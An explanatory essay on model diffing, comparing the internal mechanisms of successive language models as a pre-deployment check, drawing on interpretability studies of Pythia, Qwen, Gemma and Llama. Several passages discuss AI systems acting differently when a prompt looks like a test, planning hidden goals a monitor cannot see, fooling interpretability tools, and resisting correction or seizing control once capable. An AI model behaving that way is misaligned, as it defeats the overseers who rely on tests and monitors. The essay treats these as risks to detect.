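# Comparing the internal mechanisms of successive AI models as an early warning before deployment

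## Why matching behaviour may not be enough when a model is scaled up

AI developers release language models in series, each usually larger and more capable than the last, and they test how each new model behaves before releasing it. A proposed second check is to compare the internal mechanisms of successive models. Researchers examine whether the new model arrives at its answers by the same computations as the old one. This is called model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. It remains mostly a proposal for the largest new models. *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, described a method for comparing models of unrelated design, but the company had not yet applied it to the most capable, or frontier, models.

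Suppose millions of people have used a developer's model for a year, many of them in ways the developer hadn't planned for. Staff have read the complaints, patched the failures and learned a fair amount about where the model goes wrong. The developer then trains a successor ten times larger, which scores like its predecessor on every safety test. Before releasing it, the developer has to decide whether the year of use still counts as evidence. If it does, the release is a modest step, but otherwise the developer knows only what the tests covered about the new model.

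A language model is in effect an enormous formula, and training sets its adjustable numbers, the parameters. A developer can scale up the successor by giving it more parameters, training it on more data (mostly text), or using more training compute, which is the total amount of arithmetic that training takes. These tend to rise together, since doubling the parameters roughly doubles the arithmetic even if the text stays the same. But in a "mixture of experts" design, a router activates only a few blocks of parameters for each piece of text, so a model with far more parameters may need little more arithmetic per word.

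### The argument for releasing models in steps

The case for treating the predecessor's record as evidence rests on a policy called iterative deployment, which OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas, to arrive in a single jump. In keeping with that view, it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. It now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, deployment helps safety because developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.

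Written out as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Each new model is a small step from the one before.
2. When a model fails, the failure shows up while people can still correct it.
3. What people learn from correcting one model carries over to the next.

If all of these hold, a developer that scales up in steps, watching each model and correcting problems, can reach very capable systems without facing a danger that nothing had prepared it for.

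There is decent evidence that deployment reveals problems that tests miss. In OpenAI's *language model safety and misuse*, an earlier statement about the company's experience since it opened its models to outside developers in June 2020, staff reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones they had feared most, and that real use had exposed limitations in existing evaluations. If a year of real use revealed problems in the old model that the tests had missed, matching scores on the same tests can hardly substitute for a year of real use of the new one.

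A hidden change of mechanism would break the premise that lessons from one model carry over to the next. Even if the new model differed only slightly on every measured behaviour, and all the old model's failures had been found in good time, the lessons might concern a computation that the new model no longer performs. OpenAI partly concedes this when it calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that there can be important phase changes between models, after which the old precautions either stop working or no longer match the new threats.

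### Why the mechanism matters at all

If two models give the same answers, it isn't obvious why anyone should care how they get them. An ordinary case helps.

A cinema usher keeps under-eighteens out of certain films by reading the date of birth on each identity card and working out the customer's age. When she retires, the manager tests a replacement on fifty local cards, and he sorts them all correctly. The manager doesn't notice that the replacement never reads the date and instead looks for the orange border that minors' cards have in this town. As long as all the customers are local, both ushers make the same decisions, and her ten years without a mistake seem a fair guide to how he will do. Then a fifteen-year-old from another town shows him a plain blue card, and he lets her in. Testing him on another fifty local cards would not have revealed the problem, but watching where he looked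 would have.

Let f be the function the old model computes, g the function the new model computes, and T the set of test inputs. Matching behaviour means that g(x) is approximately equal to f(x) for every x in T. The deployment record is evidence about f on a far larger set D, everything users typed during the year. The developer wants to draw a conclusion about g on D and beyond, but agreement on T is not enough, because any number of functions agree with f on T and differ from it elsewhere. The developer must also assume that whatever makes g agree with f on T makes it agree outside T. Similar training is some reason to believe this. A shared mechanism would be a better reason, and researchers can in principle check for one before release.

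The developer also can't remove the worry by adding more tests to T. As Anthropic points out, people write the tests, so the tests cover only the risks people have already thought of and learned to measure.

A change of mechanism can be an improvement. A larger model may well replace a crude shortcut with a computation that does the job properly. But the change makes the old model's record weaker evidence of how the new model will behave, so the developer has to test the new model as a new model.

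### The objection that there is no rehearsal

Some critics think lessons from earlier models will fail to carry over where it matters most, whatever the developer compares. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He and his colleague Nate Soares expand on this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. A long passage from the supplement appears in the discussion of *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, from After, when it could do both. Every experiment that people can survive takes place Before, but alignment, meaning that the AI's aims are the ones its makers intended, has to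 hold After. They compare this to considering a man called Bob for dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town, but you would learn little from his good conduct there, because the townspeople could still beat him up.

In this argument, an AI's mind may change between Before and After, and its opportunity does change. Only the first change concerns mechanisms. An AI is likely to change a good deal as it grows more capable, and if AIs build smarter successors, the successors' internals are likely to differ from the ones researchers studied. Any lesson then depends on an untested theory of how minds change along the way. The opportunity changes even if the mind stays the same. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) gives the example of lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether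 to trust him with a billion. The test fails even if he is the same person, because he can work out when stealing is worth his while.

A developer can use a comparison of internals to judge whether trust in the old model extends to the new one, but not whether the old model deserved that trust. Suppose both models share a mechanism that produces good behaviour only because it has had no opportunity to do otherwise. The comparison would find no change, but that result shouldn't reassure the developer.

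Yudkowsky's longest example is the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in September 1992 and lost three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics almost exactly, but he argues that tests on the ground would still not have reproduced eleven months of slow leaking in zero gravity. He stresses that people can still learn from weaker systems, since NASA learned a lot from earlier probes and the mission nearly worked.

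In the LessWrong discussion, an alignment researcher who expects continuity answers this objection by asking the reader to picture a sequence of models M₁, M₂ and so on, with growing abilities and no single day on which everything is at stake. For the objection to hold, some model Mₙ would have to acquire secret aims, care about nothing short of taking over the world, identify with later models, and wait until Mₙ₊ₖ could act. It would also have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He finds that very unlikely. He expects failures of growing size along the way, and if things do end badly, he thinks it will be because people "had many shots and missed them all". Clara Collier makes a related point in her review of the book, which *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes and disputes. She argues that if progress is continuous, even fairly fast, people will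 have more than one shot.

The researcher grants that a model's tendencies may get worse with scale, but the reply depends on the claim that people would observe this happening. Another participant was less sure, and noted that models often look good under light optimisation and then go wrong when training pushes harder on the same measure. If a model's mechanism changes while its test scores stay the same, people watching the scores won't see the change. The continuity camp can still say that the change would show up as a small accident in the world before a large one. That may be so, but the warning would then come after the model had been released.

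The two camps also disagree about how far apart they are. In the LessWrong comments on *Irretrievability*, one reader collected statements by Paul Christiano, Sam Marks and Joe Carlsmith, all of whom work on AI risk, that developers do get to learn from non-fatal failures. Marks had written that deceptive behaviour may appear in AI systems before they can deceive competently. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that nobody denies this, and that the question is whether people will learn enough. A critic replied that the disagreement must then be about how much transfers from weaker systems to stronger ones, and that historical analogies can't be used to measure this. The critic seems right, since the loss of the Mars Observer shows that new conditions can catch out careful people but is very weak evidence of how often that will happen with language models. Comparing two models' internals is one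 of the few ways to get evidence in advance about transfer from one particular model to the next. One commenter in the same discussion, who shares the worry that there will be only a single try, places much of their remaining hope in interpretability because catching a problem early turns a critical failure into an ordinary one.

### What researchers look at inside a model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network when it produces an output. Researchers work from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations are computed anew for every input. A large model produces thousands of them at each of its layers, the successive stages of the computation, and a single activation seldom means much on its own.

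The activations at one layer of a network can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that represents a recognisable concept or property, such as French text or a polite refusal. Researchers have had more success working with directions than reading features off individual neurons (the network's single units), which generally fails. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap.

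A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling the overlapping features apart. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Call the activations a, the dictionary directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and the strength of each feature on a given input fᵢ. The autoencoder computes the strengths from a, rebuilds an approximation â by adding up the directions in those strengths, and trains to make this quantity small:

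‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance penalises a poor copy, the sum penalises switching on many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Because only a few features switch on for each input, each feature tends to represent something specific. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, a 2025 paper, credits the technique with extracting millions of features from language models.

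A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for what a model does on one task. In image-recognition networks, researchers found a simple circuit that detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combines the results to recognise a dog whichever way it faces.

A feature or circuit that activates alongside a behaviour may not cause it, so researchers intervene to test whether it does. In an ablation, they remove a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero, and see what the model can no longer do. If they remove the left-facing detector, the network should start to miss dogs that face left. In steering, they strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs. Anthropic reports an example from Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that ordinarily refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. When the researchers suppressed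 a feature for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party, the model discussed the massacre. When they amplified the feature, the model produced highly pro-government statements.

### Reviewing a model by what has changed

The idea of using these tools to study the difference between two models predates most of the tools. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reported the opinions of Chris Olah, who then led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team. Hubinger warned that the account was his own interpretation. In it, the main use of interpretability is to give researchers a second chance before deployment. They look at what a model has learned and, if it has picked up a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, discard it and try again. Hubinger adds that this depends on the model not actively trying to deceive the tools.

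The post also describes something close to the usher problem. It quotes an earlier article that Olah co-wrote, about training models with human feedback on how they reach decisions as well as on the decisions themselves, so that they get things right "for the right reasons". The article also warns that developers who train a model to look good through an interpretability tool may end up with one that fools the tool, which is still a risk.

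Hubinger's 2019 post described model diffing as a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts. The use he had in mind was to follow a single model through training, so that an overseer could see how it was changing. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) later proposed that reviewers might judge a new model's safety by how it had changed "from a previously deployed model", as programmers review an update by its changed lines. This Anthropic group, which included Olah, traces the problem of model diffing back to the Clarity team in 2018.

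Programmers review a software update by reading only the lines that changed, and a reviewer could compare two AI models in a similar way. This works best when the new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one, meaning that the developer trained the finished model a little further. Lindsey and colleagues cite several results suggesting that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's internal structure in place, which would give the reviewer a short list of changes to read. A larger successor is harder to compare. If the developer trained it from scratch, it has a different number of neurons, and none of them corresponds to a particular neuron in the old model. A neuron-by-neuron comparison would therefore mark everything as changed, just as a line-by-line diff would for a program rewritten in another language.

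So the comparison has to be between the models' features. To do this, the 2024 work introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes several models with one shared dictionary. The researchers applied it to ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, then looked for groups of layers that tended to share features. The early layers of all three models grouped together, as did the late layers. The smallest model's middle layers formed one group and those of the two larger models formed another, which the researchers took as a sign that new kinds of internal representation appear with scale. They called the analysis very preliminary and had not yet looked at which features were responsible.

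## What counts as a changed mechanism, and what changes with model size

"Changed mechanism" needs a narrow definition before developers can use it in a release decision. In the loosest sense, every scale-up changes the mechanism, because the neurons of a larger model trained from scratch don't match up with those of the old one.

### Four levels at which two models can differ

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all of today's models are transformers, whose layers contain two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position separately. An edge connects one component's output to another's input, and a circuit is a set of heads, MLPs and edges.

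Researchers can compare two such networks at four levels:

1. Components: which heads, MLPs and edges do the work.
2. Representation: which patterns of activation stand for a concept, and how those patterns relate to one another.
3. Algorithm: which steps lead from the input to the output.
4. Dependence: which facts about the input or the situation the behaviour turns on, for instance whether a prompt looks like a test.

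*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, a theoretical paper by Sun and Toneva (2026), treats circuits, representations and algorithms as separate descriptions of one network. The two cinema ushers' decisions depended on different things, hers on the date of birth and his on the colour of the border.

To show a change of components, researchers find the circuit for a task in each model and compare the two. They match attention heads by what they do, such as copying a name, rather than by position. To show a change of representation, they can measure how far apart a set of concepts lie in each model and correlate the two tables of distances. This works even if the two activation spaces have different numbers of dimensions. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) did this for emotions in two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion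 parameters, and found a rank correlation of 0.919. The layout of emotions had hardly changed between the two, though this is only one pair of models.

Testing whether two models use the same algorithm takes more work. Researchers have to reverse-engineer the steps in one model, then intervene in the other to see whether each step has the same effect there. To test whether the output depends on a particular fact about the input, they vary that fact while holding the rest fixed, or suppress the feature that represents it, and check whether the output changes.

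A change at one level need not cause a change at the next. Two heads can swap functions without changing the steps. The steps can also change while the behaviour still depends on the same facts. For example, Sun and Toneva built 600 small networks that checked whether ten numbers were a reordering of 1 to 10, all with at least 96% accuracy. Some sorted the list and others counted duplicates, but with both methods the answer depended on whether any number repeated.

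The reverse case should worry a developer more. A successor could reuse its predecessor's entire circuit for refusing harmful requests and add one edge, which carries a signal that the prompt looks like a safety test. The two models would share nearly all their components, arrange their concepts in the same way, and follow the same steps apart from one extra check. But the successor might refuse only when the prompt looks like a test, and a similarity score of 99%, though accurate, would not reveal this.

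Even a perfect map of a model's components wouldn't show which algorithm it runs. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that several algorithmic descriptions can fit one circuit and several circuits can carry out the same algorithm.

Dependence determines how far the old model's record applies to the new one. The other levels matter as evidence about dependence, but most research on model size concerns components and algorithms.

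### Simple tasks in the Pythia models

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), is the earlier baseline for what stays the same when model size changes. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved checkpoints from each model's training. They looked for circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, a fortyfold range, and tested only behaviour in larger models, up to 12 billion. The models have similar designs and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so size is almost the only difference between them.

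They chose four tasks that even small models can do:

- Indirect object identification: after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary".
- Gendered pronouns: after a sentence about Paul being a good cook, it should prefer "he" to "she".
- Greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it should put most of its probability on numbers above 32.
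- Subject-verb agreement: after "The keys on the cabinet", it should prefer "are" to "is".

By the end of training, all the models except the weakest, 70M, performed about equally well on each task. The study therefore compares the internal mechanisms of models whose measured behaviour matches, which makes it relevant to a developer whose successor model scores about the same as the old one.

To find the circuits, the researchers paired each sentence with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. In the first task they made Mary give the drink, so that the right answer became "John". An edge matters if feeding it the corrupted activation, with everything else left alone, moves the output towards the wrong answer. Testing every edge this way takes a number of runs that grows with the size of the model. Tigges and colleagues therefore used edge attribution patching with integrated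 gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates all the effects together from a fixed number of runs. For an edge from component u to component v the estimate is roughly

score(u → v) ≈ (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ḡᵥ

where aᵤ is u's output on the clean sentence and a′ᵤ its output on the corrupted one. The term ḡᵥ is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input, that is, how fast the loss changes as this input changes. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one, because a gradient at a single point can be misleading.

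They then ranked the edges by the absolute value of their scores and searched for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that kept at least 80% of the whole model's performance when every other edge carried corrupted activations. The search covered sets from a single edge up to 5% of the model's edges. A circuit that meets the 80% threshold can leave out parts that contribute to the behaviour, and the researchers say no definitive method exists for checking that a circuit is complete.

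The components were unstable even within a single model. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover, which finds the correct name and copies it to the output, after about 4 billion tokens of training. It abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday, lost that function as a head in a later layer took it over. The model's scores on the tasks barely changed throughout. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, where other components make up for a lost one, may help keep the output steady, but they left the question open.

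To see whether the algorithm changed as well, they worked out how Pythia-160M identifies indirect objects at the end of training. Induction heads, which help a model continue patterns from earlier in the text, supply information about the repeated name, John. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that information to make later heads attend less to John. Name movers then copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

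For each of these steps, the researchers divided the effect of ablating the named heads by the effect of ablating every component that could have influenced the step. If the heads mattered no more than anything else, the ratio would be close to zero. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads. They stayed steady through training, even when heads changed function. The larger models scored high on the same measures, so the same procedure appears to account for the behaviour from 160M to 2.8B, though the 70M model never learned the task.

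The algorithm wasn't quite identical at every size. Larger models also use duplicate-token heads, which detect that a token has occurred before and so provide another source of information about the repeated name. The 160M circuit has no such heads. The components therefore differ, and arguably the algorithm differs slightly, between models that perform about equally well.

Tigges and colleagues also found that circuits tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of components in its circuit was 0.72 for indirect objects and for subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead measured the share of a model's edges kept in the circuit, which fell in its experiments on Pythia models from about 30% at 70M parameters to about 3% at 1.4B. These results are compatible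 because the total number of edges grows quickly with model size, so a circuit can gain components and still take up a smaller fraction of the network. A developer who compares circuit sizes therefore has to say which measure they used.

Sun and Toneva studied the indirect-object task with a different method. They altered parts of each model outside its circuit to produce variants that should run the same algorithm, then tested whether they could tell two models apart by their variants' activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that they could not, the average was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within OpenAI's GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. By this measure, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B run the same algorithm on the task, although the larger has more than seventeen times as many parameters. GPT-2 and Pythia models generally run different algorithms. Tigges and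 colleagues had already noticed that copy-suppression heads hurt performance on this task in GPT-2 but help in Pythia.

This matters because a successor often differs from its predecessor in more than size. The developer may also change the architecture, data and training method, which makes the two more like models from different families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that models of about a billion parameters from different families used different circuits for the same tasks. If that also holds for larger models, researchers would have to analyse each frontier model from scratch.

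Tigges and colleagues studied a narrow range of easy tasks in one model family. They think it very possible that the trends would differ for harder tasks, which small models can't solve and which allow more kinds of solution. This limit is serious for a safety comparison, because a task like finding the name that has appeared once has a limited number of solutions, while a model can decline a dangerous request for many reasons, including that the request resembles one from training, that the model represents the harm, or that the model represents being watched.

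### Planning for a later word in the Qwen-3 models

A model that writes one token at a time can sometimes compute a later word first and fit the earlier words to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for this kind of planning in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They were interested partly because of safety, since a model that plans in its activations could pursue a hidden goal without writing anything a monitor would catch.

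Earlier work had often counted a model as planning if researchers could decode a future word from its activations. Hanna and Ameisen think this is too generous, since one could decode the future output of a model that always writes the same word. Their definition has two causal parts. Given an input of n tokens, the model must have an internal representation of some word or concept t that

- causes the model to output t at position n + k, for some k greater than 1 (forward planning), and
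- causes the model to output a context that makes t fit (backward planning).

They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin by the time it has processed "Texas". If ablating that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, this is forward planning. But there is no backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin doesn't affect the word in between.

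Their main test does require it. The model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", but the model can reliably choose "an" only if it already represents the next word internally. The dataset had 458 such descriptions of jobs and objects, 353 needing "a" and 105 needing "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14B model got more than 80%.

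The researchers used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can trace how one feature influences the next. In a typical circuit from the 14B model, a feature for accountants activates features that promote the word "accountant", which then activate others that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made models do worse on "an" cases they had previously got right, and multiplying the features by five made models do much better on cases they had got wrong. Boosting randomly chosen features had no such benefit.

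Most of the planning features' influence seems to pass through intermediate features, as Hanna and Ameisen's account of planning predicts. When they boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the accountant feature pushes up "an" directly, without any planning.

Planning grew gradually with model size. The two smallest models rarely had any planning features active. The 4B and 8B models had many when they answered correctly and far fewer when they failed, while the 14B model had many in both cases. Boosting the features also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they already had a partial form of the mechanism.

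Planning also varied by task. The larger models planned forward when writing rhyming couplets. When researchers swapped the rhyme features, the 14B model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't fit the new one any better than before, so there was little sign of backward planning. When the model had to choose between "el" and "la" before a Spanish noun, the researchers found few planning features, and intervening on them had little effect. They conclude that models learn to plan separately for each kind of case, starting with the common ones, rather than acquiring a general planning mechanism.

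Hanna and Ameisen report no two of these sizes with similar accuracy but different planning features, the case that matters most to a developer whose two models score alike. In a second task, which depends on subtraction (five dogs, four leave, now there "is" one), the 8B and 14B models both always chose the right verb, but the paper describes no difference between their planning features there. The 0.6B and 1.7B models matched on "a" and "an" because both always gave the same answer, and neither had much planning to compare. Where planning features clearly differed, as between 8B and 14B on "an", accuracy differed too, so an ordinary test would have shown a change.

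A side experiment in the paper comes closer to showing a hidden difference. The researchers supplied the verb in the subtraction task and let the model fill in the number. With the correct verb, models of every size gave the right number. With the wrong verb, models up to 8B were still right nearly every time, even if that meant writing "there are 1 dog", while the accuracy of the 14B and 32B models fell sharply. When the wrong verb was "is", these larger models tended to write 1, which is the wrong answer but agrees with the verb.

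The 8B and 14B models therefore matched on choosing the verb and on giving the number after a correct verb, but behaved differently when the input was altered. The difference is that the larger model's number depends on the verb as well as on the arithmetic. Hanna and Ameisen don't trace this difference to particular features and say its root is less clear. They found it without looking inside either model, by trying an input that a normal test set would leave out.

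### Where the rhyme information sits

Models can also differ in where they hold information they will need later. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied this with rhyming couplets in fourteen models: Qwen3 up to 32B, Google's Gemma-3 up to 27B and Llama-3 up to 70B. If the first line ends in "fright", the model has to end the second with a word like "night". It could look back at "fright" when it needs the rhyme, or it could gather the information at the line break, before it writes any of the second line, and use that instead.

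The researchers first trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at one position. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the word clearly better than one at the next position, and in Gemma-3 the gap widened steadily with size. Judging by the probes alone, all three families seem to develop planning at the line break as model size increases.

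They then tested whether the models use this information. They ran a model on a line ending in "fear", copied its activations at the line break into a run on the line ending in "fright", and counted how often the second line now rhymed with "fear". When they did this at every layer, the rate was 0% for Gemma-3-12B and 67% for Gemma-3-27B. It was 7% or less in every Qwen3 and Llama-3 model, where the last word of the line generally controlled the rhyme.

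In the 27B Gemma model, control passes from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this handoff to five attention heads, which alone reproduced about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. The estimates come from five pairs of prompts, and the rates varied widely between pairs, but a separate steering experiment showed the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

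This is the most abrupt internal change with size in any of these studies, and it seems harmless. The rhyme still depends on the last word of the first line, but the larger model carries that information by another route. However, Ma and Rui don't report how well each size rhymes without intervention, so it is unclear whether the 12B and 27B models were equally good at the task despite their different mechanisms.

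Which models a reviewer flagged would also have depended on the tool. A reviewer who used only probes might have flagged the largest model in each of the three families, while one who intervened on the models' internals would have flagged only Gemma's. Hanna and Ameisen saw a similar gap when they had models continue a story with a new animal. Probes could often predict the animal in advance, but when the researchers replaced the activations the probes had read, the output switched to the intended animal less than 10% of the time.

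### How much change to expect from an ordinary scale-up

The evidence is strongest for changes in components. Attention heads changed function within a single Pythia model during training, circuits had more components in larger models, and the larger models used a type of head that the 160M circuit lacked. None of these changes came with any sign of danger. A developer who compares components should therefore expect changes at every scale-up, including harmless ones.

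Bayes' rule shows what follows for an early warning:

odds of danger after seeing a change = odds before × P(change | dangerous) / P(change | harmless)

If components change in almost every scale-up, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is the fraction. Suppose a developer thinks that one successor in twenty has some dangerous new trait (the figure is invented). Learning that the successor uses different attention heads shouldn't change that estimate. Researchers can use a change of components to decide where to look more closely, but they can't treat it as an alarm by itself.

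How much the components overlap may not be informative either, because harmless changes don't seem to be reliably small. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared 7B models that write from left to right with versions retrained to fill in blanks over several passes. Using only examples that both versions answered correctly, they kept the 1,000 edges with the largest estimated effect for each model and task. They then divided the number of edges the two versions shared by the number that appeared in either. The overlap ranged from under 1% on an arithmetic puzzle to 29% on the greater-than task.

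Even on the indirect-object task, where Kong and colleagues saw no shift of computation towards earlier layers, the overlap was only 9% in one model family and 19% in the other. On a task of filling in missing phrases, one pair of models overlapped by 22%, yet most of the computation had moved to much earlier layers. The overlap figure therefore doesn't distinguish mild reorganisation from drastic reorganisation. The experiment changed the training method but not the model size, so it gives no rate for scale-ups. It does show that two models can give the same correct answers through largely different edges, at least among the edges the method ranks highest.

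Changes of algorithm seem rarer. The procedure for indirect objects stayed almost the same through a seventeenfold increase in model size, and planning in Qwen-3 developed gradually from features that mid-sized models already had. Ma and Rui tested fourteen models, which allow eleven comparisons between one size and the next within a family. In one of the eleven, the line break began to control the rhyme. This is a very rough rate for one kind of change on one task, but it is low enough that such a change would be informative to a reviewer.

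It's unclear how far any of this applies to a frontier model. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) notes that most circuit research still concerns models of around 8 billion parameters or fewer, though it reports substantial continuity in the studies of larger models. For example, Hanna and Ameisen point out that circuits for multi-step reasoning in Google's 2B Gemma-2 look similar to those in the much larger Claude. But researchers chose these tasks because they are simple enough to analyse, and simple tasks leave the least room for a new algorithm.

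These studies give no rate for changes in dependence. None was designed to measure whether a larger model's refusals or honesty depend on different facts from its predecessor's, such as whether the prompt looks like a test. The closest evidence comes from a side experiment on counting dogs, in which the verb changed the 14B Qwen model's arithmetic.

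## Checking that the two models really behave alike

In the dog-counting experiment, the 8B and 14B Qwen models behaved alike until Hanna and Ameisen gave them the wrong verb. A developer who knows only that two models have equal test scores may be missing a similar difference. Before comparing internals, the developer should work out how much evidence those scores give that the models behave alike, and whether searching their outputs, which takes less work, would reveal a difference.

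### What equal scores leave open

The figures in this part are invented for illustration. Suppose a safety test consists of 1,000 harmful requests, and both models refuse 90% of them. Each model then complies with 100 requests, but they needn't be the same 100. If the two sets don't overlap at all, the models disagree on 200 requests, or 20% of the test. Let b be the number of requests that only the old model refuses, c the number that only the new one refuses, and n the size of the test:

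difference in score = (c − b) / n

disagreement = (c + b) / n

b and c offset each other in the difference between the two models' scores, but add together in their rate of disagreement. For example, the old model might have complied mainly with requests in Welsh, and the new one with requests framed as fiction. Their scores would be equal, but the filter that staff built during the year to catch Welsh requests would not catch the new model's failures. Even if the two models' failures were unrelated, with each failing on 10% of the requests, they would disagree on 18% of them (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

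Chance adds a second problem. If each model answers its own random sample of 1,000 questions and scores 90%, the standard error of the difference between the scores is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0134

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true difference could be about 2.6 percentage points either way. The developer can often narrow this margin by giving both models the same questions and comparing their results on each one. If the models have equal scores, the standard error is then √(disagreement / n), where disagreement is the share of questions on which their results differ and n is the number of questions. The margin is about 0.9 points if the models disagree on 2% of the questions and 2.8 points if they disagree on 20%.

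To show that two models behave alike, developers should decide beforehand how large a difference in scores they would tolerate, then require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within that limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small enough test will show no significant difference between almost any two models. With a limit of one percentage point, a 95% interval, separate samples and scores around 90%, this takes about 6,900 questions per model, even if the two scores are equal.

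Rare failures are even harder to test for. If a model fails with probability p on each of 3,000 independent trials, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when p is about 0.001, so after 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows about a thousand failures in a million similar requests. If a year of use had shown that the old model fails once in 100,000 requests, the developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the new one is no worse. The trials also have to be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of thirty prompts provide closer to thirty trials' worth of evidence.

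Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* compares finding rare, undesired behaviors to finding a needle in a haystack. Standard evaluations often miss these behaviors, and users encounter them after release.

### Searching for differences that no test covers

Developers can shrink these margins with more questions, but only for the behaviours they chose to measure. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) show how much a test can miss. They edited ten facts directly in the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The edited model had barely changed on a standard personality test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. But when both versions wrote full answers, the edited one kept turning to Belarus, Albania and the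 Soviet Union, apparently because of the edited facts, one of which was Albania's capital. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception.

Pope and colleagues found these changes by black-box model diffing, which means comparing the two models' outputs without fixing in advance what to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a version that needs only ordinary access to the two models:

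1. Collect paired answers. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Extract and group the differences. A third language model reads each pair and lists how the answers differ. The researchers replace the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" land together, and a clustering algorithm groups similar descriptions.
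3. Turn each group into a hypothesis. A language model summarises the group in one testable sentence, such as "provides short and concise answers". The hypothesis names whichever model the majority of the descriptions named, and the researchers discard the group if that majority is below 65%.
4. Test the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A language model acting as judge reads each pair of answers in random order and decides which one fits the hypothesis better, if either does. The judge isn't told which model the hypothesis names.

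For hypothesis h and prompt i, let Jᵢ be 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other, and 0 if it picks neither. With n prompts,

frequency(h) = (number of prompts where Jᵢ ≠ 0) / n

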